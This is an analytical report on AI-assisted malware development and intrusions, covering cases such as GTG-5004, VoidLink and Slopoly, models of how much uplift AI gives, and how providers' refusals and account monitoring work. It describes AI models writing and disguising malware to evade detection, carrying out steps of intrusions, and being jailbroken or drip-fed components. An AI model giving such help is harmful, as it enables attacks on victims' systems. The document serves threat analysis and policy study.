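People have also used AI to get malware working and to get it into victims' networks, according to investigations published since August 2025. They range from a seller who apparently could not program to established extortion gangs. How much uplift each case shows depends on what the people involved could already do without AI.

### A seller who could not fix his own product

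Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal in Britain, tracked as GTG-5004, who used Claude to develop ransomware and had been advertising it on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware program alone cost $400. The full kit, including a console for managing victims and tools for controlling infected machines, cost $800. The most expensive product was a crypter, at $1,200.

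According to Anthropic, the seller appeared unable to "implement complex technical components or troubleshoot issues without AI assistance". Claude helped with file encryption, a separate tool for unlocking the files of victims who paid, error handling to stop the program crashing halfway through, and several kinds of evasion. The seller built the product in stages, telling Claude what to add next.

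This case supports both views. AI wrote a component, the encryption code, that the seller apparently could not have programmed himself, and it also helped with integration by troubleshooting. He seems to have needed both, but the encryption code would have been easier to replace because he could have copied a routine from public code. He would not have understood that routine, though, and would have had nobody to ask when it failed. Beginners on the forums often got stuck at that point. The debugging therefore probably helped him more than the encryption code, although he could also have hired a programmer or resold somebody else's ransomware.

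The crypter's asking price was three times the ransomware's, which gives some support to the view that evasion is the valuable part. But Anthropic does not report that anybody paid these prices. The crypter's price was also above the $1,000 top price at the crypting services that police closed in 2025, and an unknown seller may have asked for too much.

Anthropic does not name any buyer or victim of the ransomware, or any attack that used it. It calls the program capable after a technical analysis and says that such tools "can bypass EDR solutions", but it does not report testing this one against any security product. Outsiders also cannot check how little the seller knew, because Anthropic published screenshots of his adverts but none of his requests to Claude, and an experienced programmer who leaves all the work to a model may look much like a beginner.

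Better evidence that AI can help an unskilled person debug comes from ordinary software. The same 2025 report covers North Koreans who took remote programming jobs at Western companies to fund their government. According to Anthropic, they could not write basic code or do routine debugging without Claude. About 61% of their use was for the visible parts of websites and apps. They still kept their jobs, including at Fortune 500 companies, according to public reporting that Anthropic cites. Their employers had to accept the work, whereas GTG-5004's ransomware never passed a comparable outside check.

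This counts against the idea that beginners always get stuck. But a worker whose salary is at stake has more reason to keep asking until the code runs than a beginner on a forum, who can give up and download a ready-made script. Ransomware is also harder to debug than a web page, whose faults the worker can usually see on screen.

Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. He worked with the model repeatedly to make his malware more reliable and harder to detect. Samples appeared on VirusTotal from Russia, Ukraine and the UK within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic takes this as a possible sign that he was already using the malware on victims, though he may also have uploaded it himself to see which scanners flagged it. Either way, the code had become a finished program within those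 two hours.

### VoidLink and its thirty weeks

The most discussed case of AI-written malware is VoidLink, a framework for controlling infected machines that run Linux, an operating system common on servers. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on January 13, described 37 plugins and credited its developers with "a high level of technical expertise". A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reported that an AI model had written almost all of the framework, probably for one person. The developer had left source code and planning documents in a publicly accessible folder on a server.

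The developer used TRAE SOLO, an AI programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. He gave it some notes and a small existing codebase and asked for a design and a plan before any code. The model produced schedules, coding rules and task lists for three teams of programmers that don't seem to have existed. An agent then wrote the program in stages, each meant to end with working code. The earliest plan is dated November 27, 2025, and a test report dated December 4 describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

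That is about 12,600 lines a day, far more than anyone types. But line count is a poor measure of useful work, because models tend to write long code with many comments, and nobody has said how much of the total the developer supplied at the start.

The comparison with 30 weeks is weaker still, because the AI model made the estimate. Its first plan allowed 20 weeks, and the full set of documents describes 30 weeks of work by the three imaginary teams. Nobody timed real programmers on the same task. Check Point Research explained in January where the plan came from, but by March its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) described the work as "what normally would have been a 30-week engineering effort". Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network company Cisco, put the reported development time at around two months and thought a small team would have found that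 hard to match without AI. This is also a judgement and not a measurement, but it is better informed because it comes from people who study such frameworks.

Even the one week may be misleading, because Cisco Talos knows of victims going back to September 2025, two months before the plan. It thinks those victims were infected with version 1.0 of VoidLink and that the leaked documents describe version 2.0. Check Point Research believes the model rewrote all the existing code. If both are right, the developer already had a working version and knew what he wanted to change. AI would then have helped him rebuild a program in a week in November, which is impressive but easier than turning an idea into a working program in the same time.

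#### How skilled was the developer?

Check Point Research first judged the developers' skill from code that a model turned out to have written, so that assessment is of little use here. Its March digest makes a better argument, crediting the result to security expertise combined with a disciplined method. On the forums, by contrast, most people request malware from a model as if typing into a search engine. Cisco Talos believes, with medium confidence, that the group using VoidLink has been active since 2019. The group has some of the source code, but the developer may not be one of its operators.

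The security company Ontinue, however, concluded that a coding agent had probably written the part of VoidLink installed on victims' machines "with limited human review", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*. Check Point Research itself noticed a plugin that could not have worked because the developer had compiled it for the wrong kind of computer.

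Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* is based on a second leak, which contained the components that hide VoidLink on a machine. Comments in the code explain steps that no experienced programmer in this field would need explained. Elastic thinks someone who understands the concepts but couldn't write such code from scratch could now produce it with a model's help. It's probably safest to say that VoidLink's developer knew what good malware should do, and that it's unclear how much of it he could have programmed himself.

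#### Who put the pieces together?

Check Point Research describes a way of working in which the model does almost all the coding, while testing and integration are "left to the developer". This seems at first to contradict the view that AI helps most with integration.

The second leak suggests that the person and the model divided the debugging more evenly. Elastic Security Labs found at least four generations of the hiding components, including about ten successive attempts at one feature. It thinks a person most likely set the requirements and tested each version on real systems, and the model then repaired the code from his error reports.

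The model had also done some integration before it wrote any code, by drafting rules in its planning documents for how the parts should exchange messages. Such rules are meant to prevent the kind of mismatch that Botacin encountered with GPT-3, when he had to design his program himself.

To check the account, Check Point Research gave the leaked plans to the ordinary version of TRAE and asked it to build the framework stage by stage. The code came to resemble VoidLink's in structure and content. The test skipped the design work by starting from finished plans, and Check Point Research does not report producing a complete working framework. Still, the result suggests that with detailed enough plans, the coding required little from the developer.

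#### Was it used on anyone?

Check Point Research had seen no real VoidLink infections by January 13. In February, Cisco Talos reported several victims between September 2025 and January 2026, mostly technology companies and some in finance. But Talos could not rule out that the attacks were red-team exercises, in which a company pays people to attack it as a test. VoidLink records every action its operators take and has separate view-only accounts for supervisors. These features would suit a legitimate security firm as well as a government contractor.

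Elastic also infers real use, partly because the example commands for one tool contain the addresses of two real cloud servers. But Elastic's list of indicators labels those addresses as the operator's, so the servers could have been test machines.

Cisco Talos found no sign that the operators used AI during the break-ins. The operators got in with passwords they already had or through flaws in software the victims ran. So in the best-documented case of AI building malware, people seem to have carried out the attacks themselves. At least the first victims had an older version of the malware than the one in the well-known plan.

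### Mediocre code in a real attack

Malware simpler than VoidLink can be enough for an attacker. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a simple backdoor, a program that lets an intruder keep sending commands to a machine. IBM's researchers found it on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026, named it Slopoly, and called it "mediocre at best". Comments in the code describe it as able to change its own code, but it cannot.

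Slopoly nevertheless gave the attackers access to the server for more than a week. They belonged to Hive0163, IBM's name for a group that has carried out several major ransomware attacks. The group already had private crypters and several backdoors of its own, some of which it was using in the same attack. It installed Slopoly only in the later stages, and IBM thinks it was testing the tool under real conditions.

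If so, the attack would probably have gone much the same way without AI. The attackers first broke in by tricking somebody into running a command, then used the group's established malware for the early stages. IBM could not recover any of the commands the attackers sent through Slopoly, so they may have done nothing important with it.

Slopoly may still have been useful because it was disposable. If defenders catch a backdoor that took months to write, they can look for it in every other network the group has entered. The group loses almost nothing if they catch a script that a model wrote in an afternoon. IBM expects more of this "ephemeral" malware, which attackers use once and then replace, and warns that it will make groups harder to identify by their tools. The model would then have helped by writing a component, even though the group could have written a better one.

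IBM says attackers can now build such malware in a fraction of the time it used to take, but it could not time the work. It inferred from features such as long comments and clear variable names that AI wrote the script, and it did not know which model the group used. The inference is plausible, although a careful human programmer can write similar code.

### Running an attack with AI

In the cases so far, AI helped make programs for later use. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September 2026 report used AI during the break-ins themselves. Most of these break-ins began with stolen passwords or access keys, so the attackers didn't need malware to get in, but they did need to understand what they found inside.

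A company's internal systems can take a new employee weeks to learn. The affiliates gave an agent a general goal, such as finding customer records they could access with a stolen key. The agent examined the system, wrote and ran a script for it, reported back and tried again if the script failed. Anthropic says the person directing the agent often may not have understood the system at all.

This closely resembles integration, except that the agent was fitting its scripts to the victim's software rather than fitting pieces of malware together. It also needed much less evasion in the usual sense, because antivirus software has little to recognise in a script that uses a valid key to copy records through a company's normal interface.

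One of the attacks went from a single stolen key to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another went from first access to bulk theft within hours. An affiliate who had broken into a software provider took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. He then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can stand in for a password, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

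That is roughly 62 sets of tokens an hour, which an ordinary script could manage once written. AI probably helped instead with working out what to write for a system the attacker had never seen. How much it helped depends on how long the affiliates would have needed without it, which Anthropic cannot say. The company acknowledges that criminals stole data this way before AI, but doesn't say what each affiliate could do alone.

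Credentials were a more obvious limit, because an agent that can explore any system is no use to someone who can't log in to one. The affiliate who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys got most of his confirmed break-ins from that search and a similar one for leaked access keys. He ran the app search on ten rented servers with an existing scanning tool. AI evidently made him faster but not more careful, since he exposed his own server's address and several of his passwords.

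The extortionist who attacked 17 organisations in 2025 worked in a similar way. He wrote standing instructions for Claude and let it make many of the decisions. According to Anthropic, when it seemed security software might block one of his tools, Claude first disguised the tool and then wrote a replacement from scratch. He could get both from Claude during an attack, without having to find a crypter seller. Anthropic does not report how often either version evaded detection.

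AI also made it easier to repeat an attack. A Russian-speaking criminal tracked as GTG-50020 had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial platforms, and in one case sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He then broke into an AI vendor's test system and took its access keys for several companies' models. He attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days using similar methods, adapting them slightly for each company. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, but Anthropic says all of them failed.

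We can't tell much about where AI helped attackers most from the number of stages at which they used it. In Anthropic's 2025 report, a Chinese group attacking Vietnamese organisations used Claude for 12 of the 14 types of activity in a standard list of attack tactics, but it could have depended on Claude for only one of them.

### How the cases compare

The table shows what AI did in the main cases and what investigators could establish about the result. Anthropic is the only source for the cases involving Claude.

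| Case | Where AI helped | What the actor could do before | Established outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-5004 | Components, debugging and evasion | Apparently little programming | Ransomware on sale; no known buyer, victim or attack |
| Russian-speaking developer | Components, reliability and evasion | Understood Windows well | Samples on VirusTotal; use on victims only suspected |
| VoidLink | Planning, almost all the code, and fixing faults | Understood malware; programming skill unclear | Working framework; several reported victims, possibly of authorised tests |
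| Slopoly | Probably writing one backdoor | Ran major ransomware attacks with its own tools | Over a week's access to one server; commands unknown |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Understanding victims' systems, writing scripts and copying data | Suspected ties to an established group; individual skills unknown | Several break-ins and very large thefts; no ransom payment reported |
| GTG-50020 | Adapting one attack to many targets | Had already broken into booking and financial platforms | Keys stolen from an AI vendor; failed to reach the unreleased model |

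The evidence that AI gave someone a new ability is strongest for GTG-5004, but the evidence of harm is weakest there. The people behind the largest thefts may have been able to steal data without AI, and malware played little part in those thefts. These cases suggest but do not establish that AI matters much more for running attacks than for making malware.

But this pattern partly reflects what Anthropic can see. When an agent running on Claude copies a victim's database, Anthropic has a record of the theft. But if someone uses Claude to write ransomware and sells it, the buyer can attack a company months later without using Claude, and Anthropic may never hear of it. The damage malware authors cause is therefore much easier to miss than the damage data thieves cause, even if both are equally dangerous.

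### Who reports these cases

An AI company can read only the requests made to its own models, and it usually has to guess what the users did next. A security company can examine the malware but usually can't see how AI was used to make it. IBM had the script and the infected server but could not tell which model had written the script. Check Point Research could describe both VoidLink and its developer's use of AI only because he left his files exposed, so the best-documented developer is also one who made a serious mistake.

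A collection of notable cases, like the one in Anthropic's September 2026 report, can show that something has happened but not how often criminals succeed with AI. Someone who spent a week asking for ransomware and got nothing that worked would not be notable. GTG-50020 is useful partly because his failure got into the report. GTG-20006, GTG-10007 and the ShinyHunters affiliates were selected the same way, so having several such cases in one report doesn't show that they are common.

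Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. IBM's article ends with an offer of a free trial, and Check Point Research's first VoidLink report ends by naming the products that detect it. This doesn't make the technical findings wrong, but the bias is easier to see in the companies' general claims. In its 2026 annual report, Check Point Research says that AI "now builds deployment-ready malware", with VoidLink as an example. Cisco Talos, which also sells protection against VoidLink, called it "a near-production-ready proof of concept".

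Claims can also grow as other people repeat them. OECD's *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says in a machine-written summary that Slopoly enabled data theft, although IBM had not recovered any commands. IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) kept the researchers' low opinion of the code and one researcher's prediction that its mediocrity was "likely temporary". The prediction may well be right, since models have kept improving, but the Slopoly attack could not show this.

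Anthropic's incentives are more mixed. Announcing that its product helped an apparent beginner make ransomware is embarrassing, which is a reason to believe the basic facts. But the announcement also helps the company by showing that it watches for misuse and that its models are powerful. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's report that its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, appeared in only one of the 2026 misuse cases, which involved illicit distillation, where someone trains another model on a model's answers.

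Independent checking makes a large difference. VoidLink is the only case here that several companies examined in detail, and they corrected the account of a single week's work, raised doubts about the developer's skill and found possible victims. If Check Point Research had been the only source, the 30-week figure might now be accepted as fact. Nobody has done the same for GTG-5004 or Slopoly, so the accounts of those cases may need similar corrections.

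The published cases probably also leave out a good deal of successful use. IBM notes that signs of AI are easy to spot in a script like Slopoly but much harder to find in compiled programs, where the comments are gone. Help with debugging may be the hardest use to notice, because somebody who pastes in an error message from a program that copies files looks like millions of other customers. Cases that begin with a suspicious request, such as one for ransomware, will therefore tend to show AI writing malicious components, even if skilled criminals use it mostly to debug their programs.

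## How much does help with one step raise the whole?

If skilled criminals use AI mostly for debugging, its effect on their crimes depends on how much debugging had been holding them back. A tool that does one task ten times faster may barely change total output, while a smaller improvement elsewhere may nearly double it. Three calculations with invented figures show why.

### Adding up the hours

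Suppose a group needs 100 hours to get from an idea to its first ransom: 15 for writing components, 25 for integration, 30 for evasion and 30 for deployment. A model that writes components ten times as fast cuts the 15 hours to 1.5 and the total to 86.5, so the whole job goes 100 / 86.5 = 1.16 times as fast. A model that only doubles the speed of the other three tasks cuts the total to 15 + 42.5 = 57.5 hours, which makes the whole job 1.74 times as fast.

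Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

With *f* = 0.15, *S* can never exceed 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18, even if the model writes components instantly.

The benefit shrinks further if the group can buy components. If the components cost as much as the members earn in two hours, the group needs the equivalent of 87 hours without AI. A model that writes the components in 1.5 hours saves the group half an hour. Similarly, if the group already pays for a crypter, AI help with evasion can save no more than the crypter costs, so the figure of 1.74 is too high for a group with good suppliers.

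The calculation assumes that one person does the tasks in turn. Gangs like Conti had separate teams working at the same time. If each of four teams handles one task for a stream of attacks, the gang can finish an attack every 30 hours, because the slowest tasks, evasion and deployment, each take 30 hours. Doubling the speed of evasion alone produces no extra attacks, because deployment still takes 30 hours.

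Adding up hours also misleads when somebody can't do a task at all. A beginner who will never get his program to run won't finish integration in 25 hours or even 250, so it makes more sense to ask how likely he is to succeed at each step.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a novice has a 0.9 chance of getting working components, because he can copy them, but only a 0.2 chance of integrating them, 0.1 of getting the result past security software and 0.3 of deploying it profitably. If he needs all four and the steps are independent, his chance of success is

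$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0054$$

or about one in 185. The table compares him with a skilled criminal and gives both of them the same two tools.

| | Novice | Skilled criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Integration | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Evasion | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Deployment | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Whole operation without AI | 0.0054 | 0.370 |
| With perfect components | 0.0060 (1.11 times) | 0.378 (1.02 times) |
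| With integration and evasion tripled, up to a limit of 1 | 0.0486 (9 times) | 0.588 (1.59 times) |

Perfect components hardly help either the novice or the skilled criminal. The second tool multiplies the novice's chances by nine. The skilled criminal gains much less in proportion, because a probability that is already 0.9 can't triple.

The order reverses when we count additional successful attacks. Over 100 attempts each, the second tool gives the novice about four more successes and the skilled criminal about 22. Novices would account for more of the extra crime only if they made more than five times as many attempts as skilled criminals. So even if AI multiplies beginners' success rate the most, skilled criminals may still account for most of the additional victims.

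The ninefold gain also compares the novice with himself working alone. Suppose he instead joins a ransomware service that gives him finished components, a 0.9 chance of integrating them and a 0.5 chance of evading detection. His overall chance becomes 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135, nearly three times what he achieved with AI. The tool gives him no uplift over the service, unless no service will take him. AI that improved his deployment would still help, because the service leaves that work to him.

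Multiplying the chances assumes a single try at each step, and this assumption matters most for integration. A novice with a 0.2 chance per try has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Tripling the chance per try would then multiply his overall chance of success by only about 1.12. But a beginner who doesn't understand an error message will probably fail the tenth time for the same reason as the first. AI that explains the message could nearly triple his overall chance, while a programmer who would have found the fault anyway saves only time.

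### Rebuilding after each detection

Neither calculation allows for the fact that a disguise wears out. Suppose a disguised version works for *D* days before security software recognises it, and the group then needs *R* days to build another. The share of time in which the group has working malware is

$$\frac{D}{D + R}$$

If *D* is 6 and *R* is 3, the share is 67%. Cutting *R* to a quarter of a day raises the share to 96%, which would give the group usable malware for about 350 days a year instead of 243. The closest real case is GTG-20006, the espionage group whose agents rebuilt detected malware, though nobody has published its *D* or *R*.

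Rebuilding malware faster helps a group most when defenders respond quickly. If each version lasts only one day, the same improvement raises the share of time the group has working malware from 25% to 80%. If each version lasts a month, the group already has working malware 91% of the time without the improvement, so it has little to gain.

The formula assumes that *D* stays the same however the group builds the new versions. But defenders might learn to recognise what the versions have in common, such as their behaviour. If that cut *D* from six days to half a day, a group that rebuilt in a quarter of a day would be back at 67%. The formula also assumes that the group notices at once when a version stops working. Noticing two days late would reduce the 96% to 73%, so automated monitoring could matter as much as automated rebuilding.

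A group could also prepare the next version before defenders catch the current one. It would then have working malware nearly all the time even without AI, so faster rebuilding would save it only labour. Conti presumably ran its frequent tests to achieve something like this.

The share of time that malware is in use matters more to some attackers than to others. An extortion gang with no particular victim in mind can often wait three days for a new version. A spy who loses access to a ministry for three days may miss what he was there to read, and may not get back in.

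### What a whole attack costs

Real figures for any of these calculations are scarce. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues, comes closest to supplying them for the first calculation. They argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could greatly reduce the time, money or effort needed for stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. They propose tracking this the way economists track inflation, by choosing a "basket" of typical attacks and remeasuring what each one requires as models improve.

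Their method has four stages. They choose representative attacks, find the expensive phases, test AI models on the skills those phases need, and combine the results into a score for how much cheaper AI makes the attacks. For the second stage, ten offensive security experts at Google studied thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. They estimated how many days of work and how much other spending a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. At least two people looked at every attack, though for six attacks the second person only commented on the first one's figures.

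Weaponisation, the phase that includes most of the work on components, integration and evasion, took the largest share of the cost, 36% on average. Reconnaissance took 19%, actions on objectives 18%, exploitation 10%, delivery 8%, command and control 6%, and installation 3%. By Amdahl's law, halving the cost of weaponisation would cut the cost of the average attack by about 18%, and making weaponisation free would cut it by about 36%.

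In the invented 100-hour example, components, integration and evasion together made up 70% of the work, nearly twice the share the Google experts gave weaponisation. If the experts' estimate is closer to the truth for ordinary crime, even perfect help with building and disguising malware would leave most of an attack's cost in place.

There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over. The thirteen attacks were chosen for their exceptional impact, and states carried out several of them. Rodriguez and colleagues valued a year of labour at $500,000, about twenty times what a well-paid tester at Conti earned, so tasks that need many hours look expensive next to servers and other purchases. The averages also depend on the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. Without it, the share of actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%, and their average cost from $525,000 to $16,500.

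The survey doesn't show which part of weaponisation takes the most resources either. In a separate list based on past incidents, Rodriguez and colleagues name both developing new malware and evading detection as bottlenecks, but the experts gave a single estimate covering both. Rodriguez and colleagues also define a bottleneck more loosely than usual, as any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources. Eliminating a phase that takes 10% would let an attacker mount only 1.11 times as many attacks with the same resources.

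Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 AI model, on 50 hacking challenges covering separate skills. It solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers suggest that the operational security tasks may have needed fewer long sequences of perfectly written commands.

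This seems to support the view that AI helps more with evasion than with components, but it rests on very few tasks. The percentages are consistent with 6 of 15 operational security tasks and 3 of 10 malware tasks, in which case one more solved malware task would have made the two rates equal. Much stronger models have appeared since. Rodriguez and colleagues also effectively stopped short of the final stage. They published a chart of where costs might fall, but no figure for how much cheaper a whole attack had become.

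### Estimating the chance of each step

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built models much like the second calculation. They describe nine kinds of cyberattack and estimate the yearly damage from each as

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The most fully described scenario involves criminal groups of about ten people using ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, an estimated 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, for a total of $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of separate estimates for each step of the attack.

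To estimate the effect of AI, they asked how each step would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. The table gives the most likely values for the steps where they asked this question, and for the step that covers obtaining malware and other tools.

| Step | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
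|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining tools and malware | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data and disrupting the victim | 80% | 82% | 84% |

If the remaining steps are unchanged, multiplying these values gives a chance of success of about 10% with the AI of October 2025 and 13% with the stronger AI, up from 6.4%. This is only a rough guide. Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values this way and use repeated random sampling instead.

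With the AI of October 2025, the largest gain is in running malicious code, which becomes 1.22 times as likely to succeed. For this step, Murray and colleagues mainly assess whether disguised malware gets past antivirus software and endpoint detection, so the result fits the view that AI helps with evasion. They do not estimate evasion separately because it affects nearly every step, so a separate estimate would count it twice.

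The table doesn't show that components are unimportant, because Murray and colleagues assume that code was never scarce, at least for a group with about $1 million in resources. A ransomware service supplies the program, so they set the chance of obtaining malware at 100% from the start, and AI could not raise it. They acknowledge that better malware should raise the chance of success in later steps.

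The uncertainty is larger than the gains. For running malicious code, the plausible range is 20% to 90% without AI and 10% to 92% with the AI of October 2025. The estimate for this step is also slightly lower with stronger AI, 60% instead of 61%, which makes little sense. The estimates in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model that played five imaginary security experts. The experts sometimes gave lower figures for more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker AI could.

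Nine human experts also estimated this scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total damage that the human experts estimated was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated one. So people who roughly agree about how AI changes each step of an attack can still disagree widely about total damage, because they disagree about how many more attacks there would be.

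Murray and colleagues tell readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. The October 2025 column is also out of date, because models have improved a great deal in the past year.

#### Novices and experts

Across the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The AI of October 2025 increased damage most for amateurs committing invoice fraud by email. The scenarios can't test the invented novice's ninefold gain, because none of them has an amateur building malware.

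At the other extreme, estimated damage from espionage by the most capable states fell when they used the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts thought the tools might mislead skilled operators and slow them down, so they lowered several factors slightly, which together reduced the total a lot. Murray and colleagues think part of the fall comes from an error in how those experts expressed their uncertainty. GTG-20006 is another reason to doubt the fall, since a capable espionage group presumably would not have built a system of agents that made its work harder.

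The same kind of ransomware group gained more against small companies than against large ones. The estimates suggest that the skilled criminal in the second calculation would mostly attack more companies of the size he was already attacking, rather than bigger ones.

Some attacks may have no single step that holds them back. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, considers a week-long blackout affecting about 100 million people. It finds no narrow technical bottleneck and thinks the limit is probably the attackers' capacity to run so large an operation. Help with one component would barely change the odds of such an attack. An ordinary ransomware group needs far less capacity, so a single weak step is more likely to stop it.

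#### What fixed estimates leave out

A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about SaferAI's method, objected that attacks might multiply after one proved very profitable, or that victims might improve their defences as losses grew. Either reaction could outweigh AI's direct effect on any step. Krys, one of Murray's co-authors, agreed that the models' "static" nature was probably their biggest drawback for now, but he doubted that asking experts for a single overall estimate would work better.

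GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to an overall estimate for worms, programs that spread between machines on their own. The experts' median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold with AI, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and GovAI calls the uncertainty high, so imprecision doesn't come only from breaking an attack into steps.

Fixed estimates are especially limited for evasion. A 61% chance of running malicious code applies to one attempt against the defences in place at the time. It doesn't show how soon the group could try again with a new version, or how soon security companies would recognise that version too.

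## Should an AI model refuse the pieces or the assembly?

If AI helped malware authors mainly by writing components, refusing to write individual components would remove much of that help. If it helps mainly with integration and evasion, those refusals achieve little, because criminals can copy components from elsewhere. They also burden honest programmers who need the same code, and students and security testers who write simple versions of it to learn how attacks work.

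Whether refusing a request does more good than harm depends largely on who is asking. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people ask a model for file-encryption code and 10 of them are writing ransomware. Suppose also that refusing a criminal prevents only $100 of harm, because he soon finds the code elsewhere, and that refusing anyone else wastes $5 of their time. Refusing everyone would then prevent $1,000 of harm and cost about $50,000.

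Suppose 100 people ask for help getting a program past antivirus software, and 20 of them are criminals. If refusing a criminal prevents $1,000 of harm and refusing anyone else costs $50, refusing everyone prevents $20,000 of harm at a cost of $4,000. But if the criminals can easily buy a crypter instead, refusing each of them might prevent only $100 of harm, and refusing everyone would prevent $2,000 of harm at the same $4,000 cost.

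### A developer who got the pieces

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a real case in which a model refused to write malware but supplied parts for it. The company banned several ChatGPT accounts that it connects with Russian-speaking criminal groups and probably with a single operator. ChatGPT refused clearly malicious requests, including direct requests for exploits and for a program to record what a victim types, but it provided separate pieces of code useful for stealing passwords, controlling machines remotely and disguising programs. OpenAI calls some of this code, including the code for disguise, "not inherently malicious", and thinks the developer probably assembled the pieces into malware himself.

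Many of his requests required a deep knowledge of Windows, so he was probably able to do that assembly. A beginner with the same pieces might have got no further than the beginners on the forums. The case is therefore good evidence that refusing openly malicious requests doesn't stop a skilled developer, but it doesn't show whether refusing them stops an unskilled one.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the developer abilities he could not have got from public sources. ChatGPT may still have saved him a good deal of time, because he also used it to find faults and returned to the same code in several conversations. OpenAI could not see what he did outside ChatGPT, and it reports no victims.

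### What the companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from creating or distributing "malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code". A separate rule forbids them from bypassing security controls, including endpoint protection, "without authorization". Neither rule prohibits lawful research and testing on systems the user owns or has permission to test. According to the *Usage policy update*, Anthropic added the section on attacks against computers and networks because AI agents had created new risks, including malware creation.

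The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on November 20, 2026 prohibits breaching other people's systems or property, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". It does not mention malware by name. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions case by case.

Both companies treat pieces and assembly alike. Their policies can allow or forbid the same code, depending on its purpose and on whether the target's owner has agreed. A request for code often reveals neither. For example, a tester may have a signed contract with the company whose defences he is testing, but the model receives only his request for the code.

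### One request at a time

Refusing a single request means the criminal never receives the code. It also works on someone's first visit, before the company knows anything about them.

Models have become harder to talk out of these refusals. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. For Sol, the chance would be over 99%.

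Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a similar one. OpenAI also uses separate software that may catch some of the misuse the model lets through. Ten failed attempts look much more suspicious than one if the company examines them together.

### The conversation and the account

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which first reported the case of the Russian-speaking developer, describes looking at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This approach is particularly well suited to identifying evasion. Someone testing security software might ask once for help changing a program that the software had detected, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for rebuilding a program after every detection, as the espionage group GTG-20006 did.

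Seeing more of a project also helps a model judge requests for help with integration. A model can't tell ransomware from backup software by looking at an encryption routine alone, but a coding agent asked to debug the whole project may also see the ransom note and the code for deleting backups. Refusing at that point would leave a beginner with the work that beginners on the forums most often failed at. Such a refusal would probably have hindered GTG-5004, the ransomware seller who apparently couldn't fix faults without Claude, more than a refusal to write his encryption code. It would have made less difference to the developer in OpenAI's case, who seems to have done the assembly himself.

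For Astra, OpenAI has made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations. The model also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. *Path to Astra* does not explain how OpenAI identifies these accounts, so it's hard to judge how many honest testers the stricter rule affects.

A pattern takes time to appear, and by then the criminal may have what he needs. The Russian-speaking developer had spread his work over several accounts, and he presumably kept the code when OpenAI closed them. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts on the forums, and requests for services that help people get around bans.

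Some criminals use other people's accounts. Anthropic reports that in one of the break-ins by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attacker stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with that key would have seemed at first to come from an ordinary customer.

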